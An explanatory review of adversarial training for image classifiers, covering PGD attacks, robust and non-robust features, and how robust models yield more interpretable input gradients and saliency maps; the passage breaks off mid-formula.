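# Adversarial training and the interpretability of learned features in images, audio, text and other data

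## What is adversarial training, and when is a learned feature interpretable?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resistant to small, deliberate changes in their inputs. The developer alters each training example, within a fixed limit, in the way that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Researchers developed the method to protect image classifiers against manipulation. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) still count it among the most successful defences.

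As a side effect, the method also makes image classifiers depend on patterns that people can often recognise. It is less clear whether the same happens with sound, text and other data, partly because "interpretable" has several meanings.

### One adversarial image

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they attack GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes their figure, which shows a clean photograph of a panda, a perturbation, and the sum of the two, which the network classifies as a gibbon. Each colour value moved by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, and the two photographs look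 the same to a person.

Random noise of that size would have almost no effect. The attack works because all the tiny changes push the score in the same direction. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If every value moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 the score shifts by about 1,050 times the average weight. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and for weights of similar size the score typically shifts by only about 3 times the average weight. The same method works on deep networks, although they are not linear and researchers still disagree about why they have adversarial examples.

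### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training goal in the form that most later work uses. For a training set of N examples it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

In the formula, xᵢ is the i-th input, such as an image written as a list of numbers, yᵢ is its correct label, and δ is the change an attacker adds to the input. The loss L increases as the model, with parameters θ, gives the correct label less probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change. The sum, divided by N, averages this loss over the training set. The outer minimum means that the developer chooses θ to make this average as low as possible. Without δ and the inner maximum, the formula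 describes ordinary training, which produces a standard model.

Adversarial training depends on the choice of the perturbation set 𝒮, which contains the changes the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually define 𝒮 by a norm, which measures the size of the change δ, and allow every change with a norm of at most ε. The ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, is the largest of those absolute values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. All 3,072 colour values in an image may then change at once, each by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale.

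Norms are only one way to define the allowed changes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, list others, including measures of perceptibility and sets of discrete changes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, note that the right set depends on the domain. They also state an assumption behind using small pixel changes: people do not react to them, so a model trained to ignore them should come closer to human vision. That assumption is fairly safe for a shift of 8 in a colour value, but it needs a new argument for every other kind of data.

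### Projected gradient descent, one pixel at a time

Nobody can search the whole perturbation set. Even if each of the 3,072 values could only go up by 8 or down by 8, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

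The attack starts at a random point inside the allowed region around x. At each step t, it computes ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient has one number per colour value, which is positive where raising the value would raise the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number, and each colour value moves by the step size α in that direction. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection Π then clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit.

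For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. In this example, a pixel has an original red value of 120, which may range from 112 to 128, and the random start puts it at 125. The gradients below are invented.

| Step | Gradient | Sign | After moving by 2 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | −0.0010 | − | 126 | 126 |
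| 4 | 0.0020 | + | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | 0.0020 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 6 | 0.0010 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 7 | 0.0010 | + | 130 | 128 |

The attack uses only the gradient's sign and ignores its size. The sign flips at step 3 because the other 3,071 values have changed and the loss has a different slope at the new image. The attack also has to keep each value within the scale, so a value of 252 could rise only to 255.

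Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method was designed for speed, not to find the best attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against this one-step attack with a large ε, the networks fitted that narrow family of examples and showed no resistance to PGD. The label "adversarially trained" therefore guarantees little unless we know which attack was used in training, and a study's finding that adversarial training made no difference may depend on that attack.

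After finding the perturbed image, the developer pairs it with the correct label, adjusts θ by one step of gradient descent, and repeats the attack on the updated model. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed during that adjustment if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither condition quite holds for real networks. Experiments nonetheless provide evidence that the procedure works. The adversarial loss fell steadily in training, and 100,000 random restarts of PGD on the same image ended at very similar losses.

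Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one. With ordinary training, their larger network reached 95.2% on clean images. Accuracy under attack estimates robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no allowed change produces a wrong label. The estimate is only an upper bound because a stronger attack could lower it, as the twenty-step attack did here. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a standard network that had 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. They judge that after more than a decade of work, networks are still far less robust than human vision.

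Adding random noise to training images takes less computation than adversarial training, but it reduced errors far less when Goodfellow and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training, 17.9% after adversarial training, and 86.2% after training on images with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε.

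### Representations, input gradients and attributions

In the same experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of the adversarially trained network had become "more localized and interpretable". To make such a remark testable, it helps to specify what people are looking at.

Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers from earlier layers and produces a new list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities. A learned feature is a pattern in the input that the numbers in a representation respond to, such as an edge, a patch of fur, or something nobody has a name for.

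The input gradient is the direction in which changing the input changes the model's score or loss fastest. PGD uses it to construct attacks, but it has one number for each colour value, so it can also be drawn as a picture. For a linear model it is the list of weights and is the same for every input, while for a deep network it differs from image to image.

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to a prediction. For text, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) with one number per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. An attribution drawn over an image is called a saliency map. The simplest way to get one is to use the raw input gradient. Other methods multiply the gradient by the input, average it over noisy copies of the image, or delete parts of the input and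 record how the output changes.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a model's score is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the input is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 4. The gradient is (3, 0.5), which ranks x₁ first because changing x₁ would move the score more than changing x₂ by the same amount. Gradient times input is (0, 2), which ranks x₂ first because x₂ contributed the whole score.

### Four tests that share one name

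Researchers have called models or explanations interpretable on the strength of at least four different results.

In the gradient test, someone plots the input gradient and checks whether people can see parts or traits of the class in it. If they can, the gradient is perceptually aligned. This judgement is about the model as much as the picture. The gradient of a standard image classifier usually looks like static, but it correctly shows the pixels where a small change would affect the output most. If adversarial training turns the static into an outline, the network must have changed, because the method of explaining it is the same.

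In the synthetic-input test, which needs no explanations, an experimenter builds an input that the network assigns to some class, or treats as equivalent to some natural input, and shows it to people. Salvatore and colleagues start from pure noise and adjust the pixels until a network gives the class "cat" a probability above 0.9. For a standard network, the result still looks like noise to a person. Such images are common. By one measure of effective dimension, the images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently puts in a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 10 for natural photographs of that class. A stricter variant uses model metamers, which are synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural input. If people cannot recognise the metamer of a dog photograph, the network's representation at that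 layer barely distinguishes two images that people immediately tell apart.

Plausibility and faithfulness are both properties of attributions, and authors often confuse them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this confusion is harmful. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a person would point to. For text, researchers commonly measure it by comparing the highlighted words with words that human annotators marked. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used.

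An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the film review "Superb acting throughout. Watched on Blu-ray." and assigns it a 96% chance of being positive. In the training data, people who mentioned the disc nearly always liked the film, and the classifier has come to depend on the word "Blu-ray" alone. An attribution that highlights "superb" would satisfy almost any reader, but deleting that word leaves the probability at 96%, while deleting "Blu-ray" lowers it to 50%. An attribution that highlights "Blu-ray" would look like a mistake, but it would be correct, and only it would lead anyone to the fault in the classifier.

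Deleting words, as in this example, is the standard way to test faithfulness. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the experimenter removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds when only those words remain. Sun describes a known weakness of both measures, which is that a text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. This seems especially problematic when comparing a standard model with an adversarially trained one, because the two may well react differently to damaged inputs regardless of how good their explanations are.

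Asking people to judge an explanation also can't establish whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would tend to go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Since every explanation simplifies, they also want researchers to report how faithful an explanation is, not just whether it is faithful.

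Robust image classifiers pass the gradient test. Tsipras and colleagues found that these classifiers' gradients follow edges and other visible parts of the object, though they called their experiments exploratory. This result doesn't establish whether the classifiers also pass the tests for recognisable synthetic inputs, plausible attributions and faithful attributions. It also doesn't show whether models for other kinds of data pass any of the four tests. For sound and text, Cresswell (2025) claims in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that the match with human perception is missing and that explanations can lose fidelity.

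## What do image classifiers learn differently under adversarial training?

The claim that robust image classifiers learn different features comes from a few experiments in 2018 and 2019. Most of them compare two networks with the same architecture and training photographs, one trained normally and the other adversarially. Later researchers disputed parts of this work, mainly its account of the patterns that adversarial training removes.

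### Following the gradient a long way

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The training attacks were weak, with ℓ∞ limits of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 (about 1.3/255) on Restricted ImageNet, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Even so, the robust networks' gradients traced the outlines of objects. The group only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display, so the outlines can't have come from smoothing.

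An input gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. To see what larger changes look like, the group ran PGD with limits far above those used in training. For a network trained on Restricted ImageNet with an ℓ₂ limit of 1, they used a limit of 40, which is enough to move every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by about 26 on the 0–255 scale. The attacked photograph looked like the original with noise on top when the network was standard, but often looked like a photograph of another class when the network was robust. Blending this second kind of image with the original gave believable images in between.

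The training objective only penalises errors on changes within the small limit, so the resemblance that appears after such a large change is a by-product. However, the evidence for it consists of pictures, and nobody asked participants to name them, as researchers later did with model metamers.

### From a representation back to an image

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a common image classification architecture. The network combines this layer's outputs linearly into class scores. Their adversarial training limited image perturbations to an ℓ₂ norm of 3. On Restricted ImageNet, the adversarially trained network classified 92.39% of clean images correctly and 81.91% under attack, compared with 98.01% and 4.74% for the standard network.

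Suppose x₁ is a photograph of a dog and x₂ a photograph of a turtle. Write R(x) for the representation of an image x. The experimenters changed the dog's pixels by gradient descent, for up to 10,000 steps, to bring its representation as close as possible to the turtle's:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

It is easy to alter a photograph of a dog until the standard network gives it nearly the same representation as an image of a turtle, but the result still looks like the dog. With the robust network, matching the representations turns the photograph into something like the turtle, though not an exact copy. The same happened when starting from other photographs or from random noise. It also worked for target images from classes that were absent from training, so the representation had captured more than what separates the nine training classes.

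The robust network's insensitivity extends well beyond the size of change used in training. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the length of δ, the network's representation did not come close to the target until the limit was far larger than the 3 used in training. The need for a large change is therefore more than a trivial consequence of training the network to be insensitive to small ones. The pictures also show that the large change was not meaningless noise.

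They also changed images to maximise individual numbers in the representation, one at a time. In the robust network, some of these numbers corresponded to stripes or to red limbs, and the same pattern appeared whichever image they started from. The real test photographs with the highest values for a number also contained its pattern. This is a useful check because the optimisation did not produce those photographs.

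The same procedure gave mostly unintelligible images for standard networks. Earlier researchers had got more attractive pictures from such networks by adding constraints, such as shifting and rotating the image during the optimisation, but a pattern may then come from the constraint rather than the network. Even with constraints, Engstrom and colleagues could not match the numbers in the representation of VGG16, another standard network, to recognisable concepts.

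The results on the full ImageNet were nearly identical, but the robust network classified only 57.90% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the standard network.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The robust network's lower accuracy is odd if it has simply learned better features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the loss occurs because the standard network also uses patterns that predict the label well but that people don't see.

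They define these terms for a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that for some ρ above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho$$

A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed change, so that for some γ above zero:

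$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation set 𝒮, so a pattern can be robust against one attacker but not another.

An artificial dataset from Tsipras and colleagues illustrates the definitions. Each input has one strong value, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak values, which are mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. Each one alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average is correct about 99.9% of the time. By the first formula, the average has a usefulness of 0.95 and the strong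 value has a usefulness of 0.90, so ordinary training favours the average.

Suppose an attacker can move every value by up to 0.06. Pushing each weak value against the label moves their average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, so the average's agreement with the label falls from 0.95 to −0.95. The same shift is too small to change the strong value's sign, and its agreement falls only from 0.90 to 0.84. The strong value is therefore a robust feature, while the average is useful but non-robust.

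More data would not remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that for an attack of this strength, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this dataset has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong value gets 95% on both. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training against stronger attacks also lowered clean accuracy more, from 92.20% with ordinary training to 86.54% with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and 79.57% with a limit of 8/255.

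### Ordinary training on altered photographs

If the account is right, removing the non-robust features from the data should allow ordinary training to produce a fairly robust network. Nobody has a list of these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to filter them out, with the same inversion procedure as Engstrom and colleagues.

They first trained a robust ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, which is enough to change every colour value by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale. For each training image x with label y, they picked another training image at random, altered it over 1,000 steps until the robust network's representation of it was close to that of x, and stored the result with the label y. The features that the robust network uses therefore match the label, while any others come from the random image and should be unrelated to it. As a control, they built a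 second dataset the same way, using a standard network instead of the robust one.

They then trained new networks on the two datasets without any attacks and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ℓ₂ limits for the attacks.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
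| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Filtered by robust network | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Filtered by standard network | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Images from the robust filter gave some robustness to a network trained without attacks, while the control gave almost none. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images are unlikely to merely encode the filter network's weights. But most of the robustness was lost, with accuracy under attack reaching only 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for direct adversarial training.

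In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make non-robust features the only ones that could help a network classify photographs. For each original photograph, they chose a wrong class, found a change of at most 0.5 that made a standard network choose that class, and stored the altered photograph under the wrong label. In one version, the wrong class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every cat, for example, was labeled "deer". A person who learned from the second version would call every cat in the ordinary test set a deer.

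On correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, a network trained on the random version got 63.3% right and one trained on the shifted version got 43.7%, both much better than the 10% expected from guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, with a limit of 3, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The training images included visible cats labelled "deer", so what the network learned about real deer must have come largely from the tiny changes.

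If a standard classifier depends on patterns that people can't see, a faithful explanation of its decisions has to include those patterns, which makes it hard to read. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that better explanation methods alone can't solve this and that training has to change too. They also warn that methods which tidy up a standard network's explanations may hide features that the network uses.

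### Are non-robust features real?

Gabriel Goh objected in the same year that the formal definition includes features that people can partly see. For example, a feature could add the shape of an ear, which is useful and robust, to some fragile noise, which is useless. An attacker can reverse the sum by changing the noise, so the feature counts as useful and non-robust, even though people can see everything useful about it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that such mixtures can't explain the results from the mislabelled photographs, because a change that carried only the useless part would teach a new network nothing about real images.

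Goh also found that the changes in the version with random labels leak a little robust information about the new class, enough to produce a small amount of test accuracy. The version with shifted labels seems less open to this objection because its visible features consistently point to the wrong class, so its lower figure of 43.7% is probably better evidence.

Preetum Nakkiran also challenged the general claim by constructing adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. A network trained on them learns nothing that works on ordinary images, and the examples do not fool other networks. So some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled this out, because their evidence that useful non-robust features exist does not show that these features account for every adversarial example.

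Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a broader challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, arguing that a truly useful feature should be useful for more than supervised classification, where the network learns from labels. They built robust and non-robust datasets by the filter method, not from the mislabelled photographs, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training, and the other three used no labels. In contrastive learning a network learns to match altered copies of the same image, in masked image modelling it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion it removes noise. For each method, they trained a linear classifier on the resulting representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original images.

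A score of 1 means the filtered images were as good as the originals. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well only in supervised training, and Li and colleagues call them shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between training methods.

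Part of this result follows from the test itself. In a non-robust dataset, an image's label is related to a faint pattern in the image but not to its visible content. Training without labels doesn't favor the faint pattern, and the noise or masking added during training may well obscure it. The low scores don't make the pattern any less predictive for a classifier trained with labels. The definition of Ilyas and colleagues is the relevant one for determining what a supervised classifier used, and non-robust features are real by that definition. Li and colleagues add that these features depend on the training objective as well as the data, which the 2019 account mostly left out.

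Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks that is less likely to overestimate robustness, to test networks trained on the robust dataset. With an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, supervised networks got about 19% right, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, they got about 12% right, but this is a harder test because it allows a total ℓ₂ change of up to 0.87. Training without random flips and crops of the images reduced robust accuracy for the ℓ₂ limit to about 8%, and replacing supervised training with contrastive learning left almost no robustness. Li and colleagues conclude that cleaning the data is not enough and that the training method has to deal with attacks too.

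### Shape, texture and fine detail

"Robust" describes what happens to a feature under attack, not which visible patterns survive. By 2019, other researchers had found that networks trained on ImageNet depend heavily on texture. When shape and texture conflict in an image, people tend to go by the shape and networks by the texture.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training changes this. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and two other collections of everyday objects, Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) and Caltech-256 (257 categories). They trained nine versions adversarially, with different attacks and limits, and one in the standard way. As a control, they also trained an underfitted network, which fitted clean images less well than it could have, so that its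 clean accuracy was about as low as that of some robust networks. They computed saliency maps by averaging the gradient over 100 noisy copies of each image. The robust networks' maps were sparse and followed contours, while the standard networks' maps were noisy.

To quantify this, they redrew the test photographs in the styles of random paintings, which destroys most texture but keeps the outlines. They scored each network only on photographs it had classified correctly before the change. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard network classified 7.25% of the redrawn photographs correctly, the control network 7.16%, and the network trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 18.81%. On Caltech-256, the corresponding figures were 16.83%, 9.75% and 19.75%.

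The robust network's advantage on Caltech-256 disappears when all test photographs are counted, because it classified fewer of them correctly before repainting. After multiplying by clean accuracy, we find that the standard network classified about 14.0% of all test photographs correctly both before and after repainting, and the robust one about 13.1%. On Tiny ImageNet the shares are 5.2% and 10.2%, so the advantage remains there.

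The opposite test cuts each photograph into squares and shuffles them, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the local texture. The robust networks generally lost more accuracy than the standard ones. With an 8 by 8 grid, all of them did about equally badly, presumably because too little of the image was left intact.

Filtering images by spatial frequency showed the clearest difference. A low-pass filter blurs an image by removing fine detail, and a high-pass filter leaves only the fine detail. On blurred Caltech-256 photographs, the standard network kept 15.8% of its correct answers, and a network trained against an ℓ∞ attack kept 71.1%. With only the fine detail left, the standard network kept 16.5% and the adversarially trained one kept 3.6%. These gaps are much larger than those for repainted photographs, so "less dependent on fine detail" may describe robust networks better than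 "biased towards shape", though coarse patterns and shapes overlap.

These datasets are small, and training on ImageNet tends to push networks towards texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) examined, among other things, how adversarial training changed the hidden layers of ImageNet networks to make them more shape-biased. This question presupposes that adversarial training increases shape bias on ImageNet too.

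Data augmentation without adversarial training can also make a network rely less on texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that distorting colours, adding noise and blurring the training images reduced texture bias substantially, while random cropping increased it. A shift from texture to shape is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

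### Robustness without adversarial training, and the reverse

Randomized smoothing can also make a network robust. It adds random noise to an image many times and averages the network's answers. Unlike adversarial training, it can guarantee that the answer stays the same within some ℓ₂ distance of the image. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) used this method with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far larger than an adversarial perturbation.

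Kaur and colleagues repeated the experiment with large perturbations (an ℓ₂ limit of 40) aimed at a chosen class. The resulting images resembled that class, much as they did for an adversarially trained network. With more noise, the attack tended to produce a single object, and with less noise it scattered parts of the object over the image. Kaur and colleagues take this as support for the idea that robust classifiers in general have readable gradients, though the evidence is again visual. Averaging may explain part of the result, because a smoothed network's gradient is an average over noisy copies of the image, and Zhang and Zhu used such averaging to make their saliency maps less noisy. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since their standard networks' maps stayed noisy after it. Training on noise probably contributed, and the much larger amount of noise in the average may have too.

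Zhang and Zhu's results indicate that adversarial training can change a network's features a good deal without making it robust by the usual measure. One of their Tiny ImageNet networks was trained against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, with a limit of 8. Under PGD with the same limit it got 0.01% right, no better than the standard network. Yet it kept 15.07% of its correct answers on repainted photographs, about twice the standard network's 7.25%. Another network, trained with an ℓ∞ limit of only 1/255, got 0.18% right under PGD at 8/255, though it may well have resisted attacks within its own limit. It kept 18.31% of its correct answers on repainted photographs, almost as much as the network trained at 8/255.

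In another comparison, the kind of attack mattered more than the size of the limit. Zhang and Zhu also tested networks trained against spatial attacks, which bend the image slightly instead of changing its colour values. These networks were about as vulnerable to PGD as standard ones, and their saliency maps did not resemble those of networks trained against PGD. Adversarial training alone therefore doesn't guarantee readable gradients. They seem to depend on which changes a network learns to ignore.

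## Why do robust image classifiers have gradients that people can read?

For a linear classifier, the input gradient is the list of weights, so we can work out exactly what adversarial training does to it. For deep networks, we have only partial explanations. One is about why large areas of the gradient go blank, and others are about why the rest resembles the photograph.

### What an attacker can take from a linear classifier

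Consider a linear classifier that answers +1 if its score w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs, is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the correct label is y, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the answer is right, and a larger margin means a lower loss. As in the panda example, the worst change of at most ε per value pushes every value against the label, which costs ε|wᵢ| of margin for a value with weight wᵢ. In total:

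$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)\;=\;y\,(w\cdot x)\;-\;\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training of this classifier is therefore ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin.

To see the effect in numbers, let ε be 0.2. One strong input has a mean of 1 in the direction of the label and a weight of 1. A hundred weak inputs have a mean of only 0.1 each and weights of 0.05. The average margins are:

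| Inputs used | Clean margin | Cost of the attack | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input only | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weak inputs only | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| All inputs | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The weak inputs help in ordinary training because they raise the margin from 1.0 to 1.5. Under attack they lower it from 0.8 to 0.3, so adversarial training drops them. Changing their positive weights would not help, because an input with mean μ in the direction of the label and a positive weight w adds w(μ − ε) to the margin under attack, which is negative whenever μ is below ε. If the weak inputs are independent of the strong one given the label, their random variation also adds noise to the margin, which raises the average loss further because the usual losses are convex.

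The artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues follows the same rule, since the attacker can move each weak value by twice its mean. They also prove how training on such data affects a support vector machine, a linear classifier penalised for margins below a fixed size. With enough weak values, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the accuracy of the strong value alone, both on clean data and under attack.

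The pattern was similar on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier without adversarial training, by using ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels. As they added pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

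The penalty on the weights depends on the norm used to measure the attacker's changes. For any norm, the largest reduction in the margin from a change of size ε is ε times the dual norm of w. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ₁, while ℓ₂ is its own dual. The choice of norm therefore strongly affects whether the weak inputs are useful. If the classifier uses only the strong input, an attacker with an ℓ₂ limit of 1 removes the entire margin. Adding the weak inputs raises the clean margin to 1.5 but the ℓ₂ norm of the weights to only 1.12, which leaves a margin of 0.38 under attack, so training against this attacker keeps them.

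### From sparse weights to sparse saliency maps

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) calculated how the weights of one-layer networks, such as logistic regression, change on average in a single training step under an ℓ∞ attack. A weight of zero grows in the direction of its input's correlation with the label. Once a group of inputs has non-zero weights, those weights shrink on average if the inputs' average strength is below ε, and they shrink faster the further below it is. The proof requires a convex loss and a group of inputs that is independent of the rest once the label is known.

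Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. In a one-layer network, an input feature with zero weight gets an attribution of zero, so sparse weights produce sparse attributions. Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for these networks, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on how much the integrated gradients can change within the perturbation set.

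They then trained deeper convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each dataset, they found a value of ε that made the attributions sparser on average with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The one-layer proof doesn't explain this result. An ordinary ℓ₁ penalty on the weights made the attributions of logistic regression almost as sparse as adversarial training did, but it was much less effective in the convolutional networks at the same clean accuracy. Sparse attributions in deep networks therefore don't seem to come from sparse weights.

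A better starting point for deep networks is the gradient itself. If the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation set, the linear calculation applies locally, with the gradient in place of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Such penalties tend to push many entries to zero.

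Lunk and colleagues prove that adversarial training favours small gradients in two-class networks with one hidden layer. Their result holds in the limit where the numbers of training examples and neurons grow while the attack size ε and the penalty on large weights shrink to zero at matching rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, training then selects one that minimises the average dual norm of its gradient plus a measure of its complexity. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the ℓ₁ norm, which favours sparse gradients. The theorem does not cover deeper networks or a fixed ε, and its training objective is similar but not identical to the one Mądry and colleagues use.

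The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After ℓ∞ training, the gradients had a smaller ℓ₁ norm and more of their entries fell below fixed thresholds, even for small ε, where clean accuracy hardly changed. The count of entries below a threshold is weak evidence of sparsity on its own, because dividing the gradient by ten would also raise it. Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem because it depends only on the ratio of the ℓ₁ norm to the ℓ₂ norm, and it also rose with ε. Training against ℓ₂ attacks did not raise it, which is consistent with the ℓ₂ norm being its own dual.

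Sparsity can't be the main reason that people recognise these gradients, because a few dots in random places are also sparse. Also, Engstrom and colleagues produced recognisable images of turtles and dogs using networks trained against ℓ₂ attacks, and such training seems to add no sparsity.

### Does the gradient copy the image?

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the resemblance between the gradient and the image directly. For an image x and the score Ψ of the predicted class, they define the alignment as:

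$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}$$

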